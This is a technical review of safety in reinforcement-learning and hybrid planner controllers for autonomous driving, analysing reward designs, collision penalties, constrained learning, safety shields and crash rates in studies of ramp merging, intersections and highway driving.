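A merging habit learned at one traffic speed can be dangerous at another. Suppose a policy has learned to join at about 7 metres per second because the highway traffic moves at that speed. If the traffic moves at 14 instead, the driver behind has to slow by 7 metres per second. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, that driver gets 12.4 metres closer to the merging car before matching its speed. None of the gaps in the original traffic was that long, so the merging car would be struck from behind because it was going too slowly.

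On this evidence, the change in traffic explains much more of the danger than the reward does, but the two could interact. A policy trained with a heavier collision penalty might leave more room, which might protect it when the traffic changes. Lubars and colleagues used only one set of reward weights, so testing this would require training several policies with different weights and running them all in the same unfamiliar traffic.

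*Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) provides weaker evidence in the same direction. It studies a roadside system that sets speed limits and controls the flow from ramps but doesn't drive any cars. Under traffic demand not used in training, the network had 109 collisions with the learned controller alone and 88 with an MPC layer above it. If each count comes from a single run, the difference could be due to chance.

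### A planner that can overrule the policy

Lubars and colleagues then combined their two controllers. The policy drives by default, and a program repeats the following check at every step:

1. It simulates what the policy would do over the next few seconds, with the highway cars moving as forecast.
2. It checks whether the simulated car keeps a safe distance from all the others.
3. It checks whether a safe continuation exists from where the policy would leave the car.
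4. If both checks succeed, the car carries out the policy's action. Otherwise the planner takes over.

The third step matters because a car can stay safe throughout the simulated stretch but end it unable to merge or stop in time. If the simulation ends with the car travelling at 15 metres per second, 10 metres before the end of the ramp and with no gap beside it, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it would need 28 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared.

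The check uses the current positions and speeds of the highway cars, so it can reject an action that was safe in training but isn't safe now, even in traffic unlike any the policy was trained on. The hybrid kept much of the policy's speed and comfort while greatly reducing its crashes. Its crash rates were 0.175 and 0.05 per cent, or 7 and 2 crashes in 4,000 episodes. Two crashes are too few to distinguish from the planner's zero, but seven would be unlikely if the hybrid and the planner had the same true crash rate.

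The planner never crashed on its own but did crash as a supervisor, probably because the policy brings the car closer to other vehicles before handing over. The forecast is still fixed, so when a driver does something it didn't include, the car may have less room to recover. A larger safe distance in the second step would help, but it would also reject more merges that would have gone well.

Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, found that a similar check made a car with a learned controller faster as well as safer. Their reward function rewards speed and penalises crashes, short headways, lane changes and time spent in the merging lane. In the densest traffic, a version of SAC without the check crashed in 10 per cent of test runs and averaged 22.5 metres per second. With a check that predicted seven steps ahead and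 replaced any action leading to a predicted collision, the car averaged 25 metres per second and didn't crash.

They also trained three other algorithms on the task. In the same dense traffic, PPO had no crashes but drove at only 11 metres per second, while ACKTR drove at 20 and crashed in half its runs. The same reward can evidently produce slow, cautious driving or fast, dangerous driving, depending on the training method. These numbers are rough because each comes from only 30 runs. The check predicted the other cars' movements using standard models of human driving, which appear to be the same models that controlled those cars in the simulator, so real drivers would be harder to predict.

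### Forecasting how drivers will react

Kamran and colleagues made the planner solely responsible for safety and let a learned policy decide only how to approach the merge. The planner assumes that the car behind the gap will accelerate at 4 metres per second squared up to 15 metres per second, and that the car in front will brake at the same rate until it stops. If merging is safe even under these assumptions, the planner merges. Otherwise, it plans to stop before the merging area, and the policy chooses between three ways of doing so: keeping up speed and braking late, slowing early, or holding a steady speed until the next decision.

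A planner that assumes the worst case can still benefit when a driver slows down to yield, because the slower car needs longer to reach the merging area even if it then accelerates. A merging car that has kept up its speed can take the gap at once. The policy learned to use the last 2.4 seconds of drivers' motion to recognise those who were likely to yield, and it approached them faster.

With traffic averaging 8 metres per second and 70 per cent of drivers willing to yield, the hybrid controller crossed in 9.4 seconds, and the planner alone, with a neutral approach, took 12.8 seconds. When only 10 per cent would yield, the times were 13.3 and 13.8 seconds. Neither controller had a collision. The reward was 1 point for reaching the goal, with a penalty for strong jerk. It had no step penalty, speed term or collision penalty, so the incentive to hurry came from discounting. With a discount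 factor of 0.99 per decision and a decision every 0.6 seconds, arriving 3.4 seconds sooner makes the goal worth about 6 per cent more.

The planner's safety guarantee depends on its worst-case assumptions about other drivers. It assumed they would brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, but the simulated drivers could brake at up to 10. In the fastest traffic, their preferred speeds were centred on the planner's assumed maximum of 15 metres per second, so about half of them had preferred speeds above it. No collisions occurred in the tests, but the planner's assumptions didn't rule them out.

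A more direct approach is to predict how drivers would respond to each plan. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, use a planning method that draws many random sequences of controls, calculates the cost $S_i$ of each sequence $U_i$, and takes a weighted average:

$$U^*=\sum_i w_iU_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{S_i-S_{\min}}{\beta}\right)$$

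Sequences with the lowest cost get the largest weights, and when $\beta$ is small, the average depends almost entirely on the best few. For groups of similar sequences, a network trained on recorded driving generates several ways nearby drivers might respond. The planner uses these responses to compute a probability of collision, which it adds to the cost, along with a further large penalty if the probability is above a threshold.

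This can make it worthwhile for the merging car to edge forward. If a driver slows in response, the predictions converge on that driver yielding, and the estimated risk falls. If the driver keeps going, the estimated risk rises and the merging car holds back.

Mustafa and colleagues' experiment is especially useful because all five versions share the same kind of planner and the same prediction network. They differ in how the predictions depend on the car's own plan. In the on-ramp test, the simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

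| How the planner predicts other drivers | Time to merge | Runs with a collision (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the car's plan | 11.5 s | 2 |
| Reacting to the previous plan only | 7.8 s | 5 |
| Only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 7.5 s | 4 |
| Several reactions, with fixed probabilities | 9.1 s | 3 |
| Several reactions, with updated probabilities | 8.3 s | 0 |

Three of the four versions that predicted other drivers' reactions merged faster than the non-reactive version but crashed more often. Mustafa and colleagues attribute their crashes to overconfidence that other drivers would yield. None of these planners learned from a reward for saving time, so optimistic predictions alone can cause hasty merging. A learned policy could become similarly overconfident if it trained among drivers who always brake.

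The full method avoided the trade-off in these runs, but twenty runs are too few to establish that it is safe. If it and the non-reactive planner were equally likely to crash, a difference at least as large as 0 crashes to 2 would occur about half the time. The difference between 0 and 5 crashes is stronger evidence, since one that large would occur about one time in twenty if the risks were equal. In a separate test of merging between adjacent lanes, the full method completed 75 per cent of merges and the non-reactive planner 37.5 per cent, so fixed forecasts can still leave a planner stuck in 2026.

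### A limit on risk instead of a price

The trouble with a collision penalty is that someone has to choose its size. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer choose an acceptable level of risk instead. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, set out the standard form. The program keeps the reward $r$ and a separate safety cost $c$, and looks for the policy that solves

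$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost, and $d$ is the cost limit. Training usually replaces this with a single expression:

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily risk counts against reward. If it is 20, one unit of expected cost is as bad as losing 20 points of reward, which is close to the difference in reward between a successful merge and a crash in the on-ramp task of Lubars and colleagues. But here the program adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, raising it while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the policy is safely within the limit, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

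Such a limit still permits crashes. If each crash added 1 to a run's total and nothing else did, a limit of 0.01 would allow about one crash in 100 runs, before discounting. The limit applies to the total over a run, averaged over many runs, so it doesn't make every moment of every run safe. Fischer and colleagues therefore train a network to give each state its own multiplier. The multiplier should be zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety, and infinite where no safe choice remains. In practice, they treat any value above a threshold as infinite.

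*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies a constrained version of SAC to a ramp in Highway-Env. The safety cost covers collisions, predicted collisions, a predicted failure to merge before the lane ends, driving beside a car that blocks the merge, and pointless decisions. A set of rules calculates the cost limit, between 0 and 0.1, from the traffic density and the passenger's risk preference, so a cautious passenger gets a lower limit.

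The system is a hybrid controller that combines a policy with an MPC module. Twice a second, the policy picks an action, such as accelerating or changing lane. Before the car carries it out, the MPC module simulates the action and checks the car's predicted position against the other vehicles. If it finds a conflict, the car usually slows down instead. Li and colleagues call this an action shield. MPC then turns the approved action into steering and acceleration, but this step has no collision constraint.

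Li and colleagues tested four versions over 400 episodes at each density to find out what each part contributed. These results are for the traffic they label high-density. The last version also learns from rewards several steps ahead.

| Version | Average safety cost | Collision rate | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a constraint | 0.44 | 1.0% | 11.59 s |
| With the multiplier | 0.23 | 0.3% | 12.08 s |
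| With multiplier and shield | 0.02 | 1.0% | 12.33 s |
| With multiplier, shield and longer look-ahead | 0.02 | 0.3% | 11.87 s |

The multiplier halved the safety cost and made merging half a second slower. The shield then removed most of the remaining safety cost. The effect on collisions is much less certain, because 0.3 and 1.0 per cent correspond to about 1 and 4 crashes in 400 runs, a difference that chance could easily produce. PPO without any constraint also had a collision rate of 0.3 per cent here, though 1.8 per cent in medium-density traffic.

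Li and colleagues tried limits from 0.001 to 0.1. The limit had little effect on the reward but a large effect on the safety cost. Both were best at 0.01, so a tighter limit didn't necessarily make the car less effective. A very low limit slowed training, and a high one made it unstable. Choosing the level of risk is easier than guessing a collision penalty, but it still takes some trial and error.

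### A planner that was faster and crashed more

Li and colleagues also compared their controller with a lattice planner, which generates a grid of candidate trajectories and picks the best one. The planner was faster in this comparison.

| Traffic density, as labelled | Time, lattice planner | Time, learned hybrid | Collisions, lattice planner | Collisions, learned hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10.44 s | 11.87 s | 1.2% | 0.3% |
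| Medium | 10.12 s | 11.46 s | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Low | 9.93 s | 10.96 s | 2.7% | 0.5% |

Over the 1,200 runs, the planner crashed about 20 times and the learned hybrid about 5. If the two were equally likely to crash, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. As in the on-ramp study by Lubars and colleagues, the faster controller crashed more, but here the planner was the faster one.

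The learned controller's reward helps explain why it drove less hastily. At each decision, it gains 0.1 points for driving close to the average speed of the traffic and loses 0.5 for driving much faster or slower. This discourages it from driving slowly on the ramp, but gives it no reward for going faster than the traffic. How hastily a learned controller drives therefore depends on what its designers chose to reward, and a planner with a cost function that favors assertive driving can drive more hastily.

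These tests don't show how the learned controller would handle unfamiliar traffic. Li and colleagues trained it at "medium" density, but their medium range includes the low and high ranges, so the controller had trained on every density in the test. This may be why its collision rate barely changed between densities. The density labels are also doubtful, because the formula for the spacing between cars gives longer gaps as the density number rises, which would make the "low-density" traffic the tightest. If the formula is right and the labels are wrong, the lattice planner had its highest crash rate where the gaps were shortest.

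## Crossing an intersection without signals

At an intersection without traffic lights, a car has to find a gap in traffic from several directions, sometimes while a parked vehicle blocks its view. If it misjudges the gap, the result is usually a side collision. A study of intersections can therefore show that a reward for saving time leads to crashes without showing that it leads to rear-end crashes.

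The intersection reward that Knox and colleagues audited comes from an early experiment on this task, reported in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained DQN policies in SUMO and compared them with a time-to-collision rule, which waits until every approaching car is at least a threshold number of seconds away. For each scenario, they used the lowest threshold that gave no collisions.

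With a clear view, the best policy decided only when to set off. In four simple turns and crossings, it was 1.8 seconds faster than the rule on average. By the break-even formula, that saving would justify an added crash risk of 0.8 per cent, or about 330 crashes in the 40,000 test runs, but the policy had 7 crashes.

At a busy six-lane crossing, a car following the rule got across within 20 seconds in only 39 per cent of runs. The learned policy did so in 98 per cent and crashed in 0.84 per cent. The rule made the car wait for every lane to clear, whereas the policy had learned to set off while cars were still passing in the far lanes, because they would be gone by the time it got there. Much of the time it saved therefore came from better prediction. Lowering the rule's threshold made it faster but less safe, and no setting matched the policy on both speed and collisions.

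The results were much worse when obstacles blocked the view. In these tests the traffic was twice as dense, the other cars never braked, and the time limit was 60 seconds. Both controllers in the table could creep forward to see more.

| Length of obstacle | Rule: collisions | Rule: success | Rule: time | Policy: collisions | Policy: success | Policy: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0% | 84.1% | 28.6 s | 7.1% | 92.8% | 11.7 s |
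| 60 m | 0% | 83.1% | 28.9 s | 7.1% | 92.9% | 16.0 s |
| 90 m | 0% | 87.6% | 28.7 s | 3.7% | 96.3% | 16.0 s |

If the reward was the same as before, it ranks these controllers in the wrong order. With the shortest obstacle, and before discounting, the rule never crashes but averages about −0.84 points per run, while the policy crashes once in 14 attempts and averages about −0.35. The rule scores lower because a typical success takes so long that the step penalties exceed the 1 point for arriving, and a timeout loses 3 points. A policy that was just as fast but crashed less would score even higher, so some of these crashes may have been mistakes.

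One of the policies learned to pull in very close behind a passing car. Isele and colleagues considered this useful in dense traffic but warned that too much of it could disrupt other drivers. Such haste could also make the car rear-end the one in front, since it enters the road at the earliest possible moment with almost no room ahead. Isele and colleagues don't report any crashes of this kind. When the view was clear, the few collisions they describe happened because the car narrowly misjudged oncoming traffic.

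### A speed reward that made a car more careful

*Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) trained the same DQN with two different rewards. Every half second, the policy chose to stop or to drive at 1 or 5 metres per second.

The first reward gave 1 point for crossing and subtracted 2 for a collision and 0.00001 for each step. Arriving a second sooner avoided 0.00002 points of step penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, it also made the 1-point reward worth about 0.02 points more, so discounting gave the car about a thousand times as much incentive to hurry as the step penalty did.

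The second reward gave up to 0.2 points per decision for speed and subtracted up to 0.8 for risk. The program calculated the risk from a worst case in which the other vehicle accelerates as hard as it can. The penalty was zero if the car could still stop before reaching the other vehicle's path, or could get clear of it with 3 seconds to spare.

With the first reward, the policy tended to drive fast towards a blocked view and then stop suddenly. With the second, it slowed down earlier and stopped less often, even though only this reward had an explicit term for speed. It also succeeded more often in dense traffic and with noisy sensors. The experiment changed several parts of the reward at once, but it shows that a policy rewarded for speed can learn to drive carefully if it is also penalized for danger before a crash occurs.

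A rule-based controller that used the same worst case didn't cross when its sensors could see only 40 metres, because it couldn't find any speed that was guaranteed to be safe.

### How fewer choices can make a car faster

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, dealt with safety before training began. Their car turns left across the path of a pedestrian, another car, or both. For every situation $s$ and action $a$, a program calculates the highest possible probability of finishing the turn without a crash:

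$$P(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}P(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the action the car takes there. $P$ is 1 once the car has finished the turn and 0 after a crash. The program works backwards from these end points, repeating the calculation until the values of $P$ stop changing. During training and testing, the policy may choose only actions for which $P$ is above 0.9999. If there are none, the car takes the safest action available.

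The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps to the goal, over 10,000 simulations per policy.

| Other road users | Unrestricted: collisions | Unrestricted: steps | Restricted: collisions | Restricted: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63% | 22.7 | 0% | 17.2 |
| One car | 0.2% | 14.8 | 0% | 22.4 |
| Both | 0.96% | 22.2 | 0% | 28.5 |

With one pedestrian, the restricted policy was both safer and faster. The unrestricted policy could have made all the same moves and would have earned more reward by doing so, because its reward favoured arriving and penalised crashes. Training must therefore have failed to find the best policy, and at least some of the crashes were mistakes rather than risks that the reward made worthwhile.

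The restriction makes the learning problem easier. An unrestricted policy has to learn from crashes which moves are dangerous, and until its estimates are accurate, a collision penalty can also make it avoid safe moves. When Bouton and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 points, five times the reward for arriving, the car never left its starting position. The restricted policy only had to learn to arrive quickly, and could drive fast wherever the program had found that to be safe.

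In the other two scenarios, the restricted policy was slower, as expected. With both a car and a pedestrian present, the program allowed only actions that were safe with respect to each separately. It didn't account for the other driver stopping for the pedestrian, so it ruled out some safe moves. The guarantee holds only if real traffic behaves like the model used in the calculation.

### A policy that sets the planner's speed

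*Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019) divides the decision between a policy, which chooses whether to go first, give way or follow a particular car, and an MPC planner, which works out the motion. The policy is penalised as soon as the planner can't find a feasible trajectory, rather than only after a crash. The reward is 1 for success, −1 for a collision and 0.5 for a timeout. Ignoring discounting and comfort, attempting to cross therefore scores better on average than waiting if it succeeds more than three times in four.

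With two crossings in close succession, the policy combined with the planner succeeded in 95.2 per cent of runs. The same kind of policy with a simpler controller, which followed one target vehicle at a time, succeeded in 90.9 per cent. The planner helped because it could account for several vehicles at once.

The 2026 study by Rahmani and colleagues compares a planner, a learned policy and a combination of the two at an intersection in Highway-Env, where the car approaches from the south and turns left. The planner follows a fixed path at a target speed of 10 metres per second and plans 16 steps ahead. If these steps are as long as the control steps, that is only 1.6 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the ramp planner. The left turn takes about 2 seconds, so the car may enter the intersection before its plan reaches the other side.

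As noted earlier, this planner has a braking rule instead of a hard constraint against collisions. When the predicted time to collision falls below a threshold, the rule replaces the target speed at step $k$ of the plan with

$$v_{\text{ref},k}=v_{\text{current}}\left(1-\frac{k}{k_{\text{stop}}}\right)$$

where $k_{\text{stop}}$ is the step at which the speed should reach zero. The optimiser balances this new target against staying on the path and driving smoothly, so the car may not slow down as quickly as the formula asks.

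This rule can only brake, which is sometimes the wrong response in an intersection. Suppose the car is moving at 8 metres per second and its rear bumper is 6 metres from clearing another vehicle's lane. If it keeps going, it will clear the lane in 0.75 seconds. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it will stop after 5.3 metres with its tail still in the lane.

The learned policy, trained with PPO, controls both steering and acceleration. In the hybrid, another PPO policy chooses only the target speed, between zero and the maximum, and the planner handles everything else. The printed formula adds the policy's output to the maximum speed, but it presumably should multiply the two, because otherwise the policy could never slow the car. The braking rule still overrides the policy's choice when the rule detects a conflict. Rahmani and colleagues kept the rule active throughout training,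 so the policy could learn to work with it. In the supervising hybrid on the ramp, by contrast, the policy drove and the planner took over only when a check failed.

### Twenty points a second

Both learned policies use the reward described earlier, with its terms for speed, survival and lane position. A car driving at its nominal speed in the middle of its lane earns 2 points per step, 1.5 of them for speed. At ten steps a second, this is 20 points a second, before any deductions for jerky driving or closeness to other vehicles. The 50-point penalty for a crash therefore equals the reward for 2.5 seconds of normal driving, and the 20 points for arriving equal the reward for 1 second. A car that leaves the road loses only 10 points, the reward for half a second.

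We can apply the audit's test to this reward with distances from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*. In the standard layout, the car starts about 35 metres before the intersection and has arrived once it is 25 metres beyond it, a trip of about 80 metres. At 10 metres per second this takes 8 seconds, out of the 13 allowed. If the maximum speed is also 10 metres per second, the three imaginary drives score as follows before discounting:

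| Outcome | Driving reward | Final reward or penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive after 8 seconds | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| Stay parked for 13 seconds | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Crash after 4 seconds | 80 | −50 | 30 |

The reward ranks the outcomes in the right order, but driving earns more on average than staying parked if it succeeds more than 23 per cent of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step, that threshold drops to about 4 per cent. The threshold for the intersection reward was 83 per cent. This reward therefore gives a policy very little incentive to stay parked when a crossing is dangerous, although crossing safely still earns more.

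Without discounting, the reward encourages a car to drive slowly. A slower trip earns the same total for speed and 5 extra points per second from the other two terms, so the best policy would arrive just before the time limit.

Discounting reverses this. The trip is worth about 119 points at 10 metres per second and about 115 at 8. The faster trip saves 2 seconds and gains just over 4 points, while a crash halfway loses about 87. Hurrying would therefore be worthwhile if it added less than 5 percentage points to the crash risk, or about 2.5 for each second saved. This limit is more than five times the one set by the intersection reward before discounting.

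The small penalty for leaving the road could also matter. If a crash looks likely, the learned policy can lose 40 fewer points by steering off the road. The hybrid's policy can't do this because the planner controls the steering.

### The planner crashed as often as the policy

Rahmani and colleagues tested each controller in 1,000 runs at each of three traffic levels. The runs started with 2, 5 or 10 other vehicles, and more arrived during each run. "Other" covers timeouts and cars leaving the road.

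| Traffic | Controller | Success | Collision | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | MPC | 89.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Easy | PPO | 83.4% | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Easy | Hybrid | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Moderate | MPC | 77.6% | 22.3% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | PPO | 73.8% | 26.1% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | Hybrid | 82.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Hard | MPC | 62.8% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Hard | PPO | 53.3% | 42.1% | 4.6% |
| Hard | Hybrid | 67.3% | 32.2% | 0.5% |
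| All | MPC | 76.6% | 23.1% | 0.3% |
| All | PPO | 70.2% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| All | Hybrid | 81.6% | 18.2% | 0.2% |

Over all 3,000 runs, the collision rates were 23.1 per cent for the planner and 24.7 per cent for PPO, which is not a significant difference. But in easy traffic the planner crashed nearly twice as often as PPO, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. In hard traffic PPO crashed more often, and that gap would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

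PPO had a low collision rate in easy traffic, but it failed to finish another 10.7 per cent of runs, mostly because it left the road. Counting all failures, the planner did better. PPO left the road most often in the easiest traffic, whereas we would expect it to do so most often in dense traffic if it were mainly avoiding crashes. More likely, it never learned to steer reliably. It may also have trained only in hard traffic, as the hybrid did, in which case a nearly empty intersection would have been unfamiliar.

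The planner hardly ever stalled, although Rahmani and colleagues write that its caution leads to timeouts. At most 0.8 per cent of its runs ended in a timeout or off the road. In the tests by Sha and colleagues, by contrast, more than half of the planner's failures were timeouts. The difference may lie in how the planners avoid other vehicles. Here the car returns to its target speed of 10 metres per second as soon as the braking rule stops detecting a conflict, so it is unlikely to wait for long.

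The hybrid had the lowest collision rate at every level, although the policy that sets its speed was trained with the same speed reward as PPO. Adding that policy to the planner reduced collisions from 23.1 to 18.2 per cent. If speed rewards were enough to make cars crash more, we would expect collisions to increase. The improvement was largest in easy traffic, where collisions fell by half. In hard traffic, the difference between the hybrid and the planner was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.053$).

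It isn't clear how much of the improvement required learning. The planner on its own always aimed for 10 metres per second, however dense the traffic. A target of 7 metres per second would still have got the car across in about 11.5 seconds and given the braking rule more time to work. Comparing the hybrid with a planner with a fixed speed tuned for each traffic level would show whether the policy was adapting to individual situations or had only found a better speed.

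The study gives no arrival times, so it can't show whether the learned controllers were faster. It also reports all collisions as one number, without separating side impacts, rear-end crashes in which the controlled car hit another vehicle, and rear-end crashes in which it was hit.

### Traffic that doesn't avoid a crash

The collision rates are high partly because Rahmani and colleagues used other vehicles that don't try to avoid collisions, and deliberately arranged their starting positions to create conflicts, some of them impossible to escape. The "hard" level uses the same number of vehicles, arrival probability and time limit as Highway-Env's standard intersection. Under that simulator's priority rules, a vehicle turning left from the south has lower priority than all traffic on the crossing road and the oncoming traffic.

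Counting unavoidable crashes makes the controllers look more alike than they are. If, hypothetically, crashes were unavoidable for any controller in 20 per cent of the hard runs, the planner's avoidable crash rate would be 16.4 per cent and the hybrid's 12.2 per cent, about a quarter lower. In the published rates, which include unavoidable crashes, the hybrid's is only about an eighth lower.

A policy trained in hostile traffic also learns that drivers won't brake to let it in, so it should be less likely to force its way through a gap. On the ramp, a policy could learn that drivers would brake. The speed reward might have caused more crashes if the policies had trained among drivers who usually gave way and then met some who didn't.

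PPO may have needed much more training. Both learned policies trained for 4 million steps, which is about 111 hours of driving, or 31,000 runs if every run lasted the full 13 seconds. Isele and colleagues used 250,000 runs for a policy that only decided when to go, and a million for one that also controlled its speed along a given path. PPO had to learn steering as well. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that more training or a better reward might improve PPO, but they wanted to compare the designs under equal conditions.

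The significance tests account for random variation between test runs but not between training runs. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from the same reward and settings, and the study doesn't report training either policy more than once. A PPO policy from another training run might have crashed more or less often than the planner.

### From the intersection to a highway merge

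Rahmani and colleagues then tested all three controllers on a highway merge without retraining the policies. They used one, two or four other vehicles and again ran each controller 1,000 times at each traffic level.

| Other vehicles | MPC: collisions | Hybrid: collisions | PPO: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 16.7% | 100% |

PPO left the road within the first few steps of every run, so these runs can't be used to judge how it would choose a gap or whether it would hurry. Its inputs include the car's map coordinates, which always referred to the same intersection during training. It may have learned where to turn the wheel on that map, which would be useless on a ramp.

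A policy that controls less of the driving can transfer better to new tasks. Isele and colleagues tested policies that decided only when to set off, while the program supplied the path. When they moved these policies between turns and crossings without retraining, success rates ranged from 59 to 98.5 per cent. The lowest rate was for a policy trained on right turns and tested on crossing the busy six-lane road.

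The planner did well on the ramp because it needs only a new path, and its braking rule suits a merge better than an intersection. Braking on a ramp usually puts the car behind the vehicle it was about to meet, but braking in an intersection may leave the car stopped in the other vehicle's way. This could explain why the planner had no collisions on the highway with two other vehicles present but crashed in 10.5 per cent of the easy intersection runs.

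With four other vehicles, the hybrid did worse than the planner alone, a statistically significant difference. The policy had learned when to slow down for vehicles crossing from several directions. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that slowing down in the same way on the ramp interfered with the planner's timing. Slowing down there can make the car miss a gap or enter the highway much more slowly than the traffic.

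The hybrid was safer than the planner at the intersection but more dangerous on the ramp. The speed reward can't explain this difference, since the policy was the same in both places. As in the ramp study by Lubars and colleagues, unfamiliar conditions made a learned controller more dangerous, but the effect was much smaller here. The planner kept the car on the road, and the policy's unsuitable speed choices added only 4.5 percentage points to the collision rate.

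## Driving fast on a multi-lane highway

A car on an open highway rarely has to wait for a gap, so timeouts hardly matter. It saves time mainly by passing slower vehicles. The default highway task in Highway-Env is a simple case for checking how strongly a published reward encourages passing.

### What Highway-Env charges for a crash

The source code from the Farama Foundation gives the car this reward once a second:

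$$r=0.4\,s+0.1\,\ell-\text{collision}$$

Here $s$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and $\ell$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the run, which otherwise lasts 40 seconds. A second at 30 metres per second earns 0.4 points more than a second at 20, so driving at 30 instead of 20 for 2.5 seconds offsets the collision penalty.

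The program then rescales the reward to $(r+1)/1.5$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The Farama Foundation justifies this by noting that scaling and shifting the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. That is true if every run lasts equally long, but here a crash cuts the run short, and the shift adds two-thirds of a point for every second the car survives. It changes the order of these three drives, all in the right lane:

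| Drive | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s for 40 seconds | 20 | 40 |
| 20 m/s for 40 seconds | 4 | 29.3 |
| 30 m/s, crash after 20 seconds | 9 | 19.3 |

Before rescaling, crashing halfway at top speed scores more than twice as much as driving carefully to the end, but after rescaling, careful driving scores clearly higher.

With the rescaled reward, a crash halfway through the run loses 0.67 points for the collision and 20 for the driving it cuts off. A second at top speed now earns 0.27 points more than a second at 20 metres per second, so it would take 77.5 seconds at top speed to offset the crash, almost twice the length of the run. For a crash in the last second, 2.5 seconds at top speed are again enough. Driving at 30 metres per second throughout still earns more on average than driving at 20, unless it leads to a crash halfway through in more than 52 per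 cent of runs.

That calculation leaves out discounting. The Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* trains an example DQN policy with a discount factor of 0.8 per one-second decision, so all the driving after a crash is worth at most 4 points. A crash then loses 4.67 points, or 17.5 seconds of top speed. If the crash comes five seconds after the risky decision, it counts for a third of that. One second of top speed would then justify an added crash risk of 17 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the crash halfway through the episode without discounting. This is an introductory example, trained on 20,000 decisions, or under six hours of driving, but anyone who copies its settings will also train a policy that gives little weight to later crashes.

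The policy's limited choice of speeds, rather than the reward, causes some crashes in this task. *BXRL* (2026), which uses a rebuilt version of the task, lists the available target speeds as 20, 25 and 30 metres per second. If the traffic ahead slows well below 20, the policy can't match its speed and has to change lanes or hit the car in front.

Researchers often blame speed rewards for poor results without testing whether they are the cause. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, suggests that one method did worse early in training on a three-lane highway because it focused on immediate goals such as speed and neglected safety. This explanation might be right, but a low discount factor or too little training could produce the same result.

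### Nine seconds per crash

An older study measured how much speed a learned policy lost when a filter stopped its crashes. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a version of DQN on a three-lane highway. Once a second, the policy chose to change lanes, hold its speed, or speed up or slow down by 1 or 2 metres per second. Its reward was

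$$r=-\sum_i e^{-(\delta_i-\delta_0)}-0.5\,(v-21)^2-20\,n-0.01\,(\Delta v)^2-0.01\,g$$

where $\delta_i$ is the distance to another vehicle in the same lane, $\delta_0$ the minimum safe distance, and $n$ the number of vehicles closer than that, which the program treats as collisions. $\Delta v$ is the change in speed, and $g$ is 1 when the car changes lanes.

Makantasis and colleagues write that the weight on speed, which they set to 0.5, determines how aggressive the policy is, and that a small weight can leave the car very slow or stopped. They chose one set of weights by trial and error and don't report results for others.

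The chosen weight is high. A car stuck behind a vehicle doing 16 metres per second loses 12.5 points a second, while the penalty for a collision is 21 points at the minimum distance (20 for the collision and 1 for closeness). The car therefore loses as many points in less than two seconds of waiting as it would in a collision. The closeness term adds little warning, because it drops to 0.05 points just 3 metres beyond the minimum distance.

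The researchers tested the policy in SUMO with and without a set of safety rules, using 100 runs of 60 seconds for each condition. Some of the other vehicles had a target speed of 25 metres per second, and others had a target speed of 18 or 16. In half the conditions, the simulated drivers were imperfect.

| Slow vehicles | Other drivers | Collisions, no rules | Collisions, rules | Speed, no rules | Speed, rules |
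|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | perfect | 2% | 0% | 20.71 m/s | 20.62 m/s |
| 18 m/s | imperfect | 3% | 0% | 20.09 m/s | 20.08 m/s |
| 16 m/s | perfect | 2% | 0% | 20.04 m/s | 19.87 m/s |
| 16 m/s | imperfect | 4% | 0% | 19.87 m/s | 19.81 m/s |

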